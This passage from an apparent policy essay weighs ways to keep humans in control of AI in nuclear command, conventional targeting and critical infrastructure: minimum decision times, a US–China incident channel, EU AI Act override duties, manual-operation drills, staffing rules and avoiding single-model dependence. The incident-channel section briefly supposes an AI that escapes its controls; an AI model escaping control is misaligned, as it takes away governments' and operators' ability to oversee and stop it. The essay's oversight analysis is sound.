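Another proposal would set a minimum time for decisions. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one participant argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. For a nuclear launch, a minimum of an hour would effectively end launch on warning. Outsiders could not check a software timer, and it would be easy to remove. Physical changes that delay a launch are easier to check, but they bring back the danger that countries will race to reverse them.

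A minimum time per decision may be more practical for conventional targeting. If each of the 20 people in the army cell had to spend ten minutes on a decision, together they could make 120 an hour instead of the 1,000 that army leaders wanted. That would be a serious disadvantage in a large war, and a commander might reasonably demand an exception for missiles in flight. But unlike an order to use "appropriate" judgement, the rule would make clear how much careful checking slows targeting.

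### Telling a rival about an accident

An incident channel would let one government tell another that a dangerous event was an accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

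Secrecy limits what a government will report, because admitting that an AI has escaped its controls reveals a weakness. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. But a government has a strong reason to report an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack, because the rival could otherwise retaliate. A government could also lie and call a real attack an accident, so a rival that receives such a report should investigate before deciding whether to retaliate.

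Older arrangements suggest that advance notice is the easiest part. A 1988 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to warn each other of long-range missile tests, and Russia said it would keep doing so even when it suspended its participation in their last nuclear arms treaty in 2023. Emergency channels are less dependable. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A US–China channel would also need regular tests that include early-warning officers, so that messages reach them, as Norway's launch notice failed to do in 1995.

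### Keeping essential services in human hands

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI in civilian infrastructure. Its AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must assess the risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days. Companies that use these systems must have trained people with real authority oversee them. The law does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

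These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a later law postponed those for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so there is no evidence yet that they work. They also leave a gap, because an operator who has the right to stop the AI may still be unable to keep the service running without it. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it does not require a utility to show that its staff can do the job by hand.

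Practicing manual operation has a better record, as the Ukrainian crews showed in 2015. American grid rules require companies to plan how they would restart a dead network and to test, at least every three years, the power stations they would start first. After the blackout of April 2025, Spanish engineers used similar plans to restore the transmission grid in about 16 hours. Their computers were working, though, so the recovery doesn't show that people could run a grid for weeks without software.

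Falling back on manual work can be expensive. When ransomware hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand from paper instructions. It kept most of its production going but lost tens of millions of dollars. Drills cost much less, but they take skilled people away from their normal work.

Staffing rules keep people available to carry out the fallback. American regulators normally require at least four licensed operators for a single running reactor, and the operators must pass regular tests, including simulated emergencies. The rule's effect is hard to separate from everything else that keeps reactors safe. Regulators have also relaxed it, approving a design in which three operators would run up to 12 small reactors. That may be sensible if those reactors need less attention, but people could use the same argument to cut staff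 almost anywhere that automation reduces the work.

A staffing rule might require the invented bank to check a tenth of its 400,000 daily payments by hand. That would take 400 reviewers and, at $2.00 a check, cost $80,000 a day, or 20 cents for every payment the bank handles. When all 50 banks relied on software, the shared harm came to $2.50 per payment, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of that harm. In an outage, the reviewers could handle only a tenth of the payments, but they could start with those for food and medicine and train more reviewers.

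Grid operators also limit their dependence on any single component by running the network so that it can lose a major line or power station without a blackout. Those in continental Europe keep about 3,000 megawatts in reserve, enough to replace two of the largest reactors. Customers pay for this spare equipment, which mostly stands idle. These precautions have worked for decades against single failures, but they did not stop the chain of failures in Spain.

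A similar rule for AI would prevent any one program from controlling more than people or other programs could replace. The rule would have to apply to underlying models as well as brands, because products from five suppliers may all run on the same model. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million computers at airlines, banks and hospitals that otherwise had little in common. A backup that runs the same software can fail in the same way, as British air traffic control's did in 2023. Independent systems cost more to build and maintain, so a company competing on price will rarely choose them unless its rivals must do the same.

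### Whether restraint helps the other side

Sceptics argue that only honest countries will keep these rules. If nobody can verify that China or Russia keeps people in control, an American promise might only slow American forces. Su and colleagues also suspect that some governments avoid firm commitments because they hope to gain an advantage from AI.

Bessent said that keeping humans in charge has "nothing to do with competition", although in the same interview he insisted that the United States must stay ahead in AI. The two goals can be compatible because both sides can lose a war. If a Russian machine launches by mistake, Americans die, so each country is safer when people control the other's weapons.

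However, as the game between A and B showed, a country can want its rival to keep people in control without having a reason to do so itself. The reply to the sceptics therefore depends on how much a country gives up by keeping people in control. A nuclear power with submarines gives up very little and lowers its own risk of an accident, so it has good reason to do so even if its rival cheats. The sceptics have a much stronger case about conventional war, where armies will soon break any promise they believe would make them lose.

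People make the same complaint about civilian rules, and the EU postponed its requirements partly to reduce the burden on business. But a country whose engineers can run the grid by hand is also harder to attack, whatever its rivals have promised, because an enemy that disables the software may gain only a few hours.
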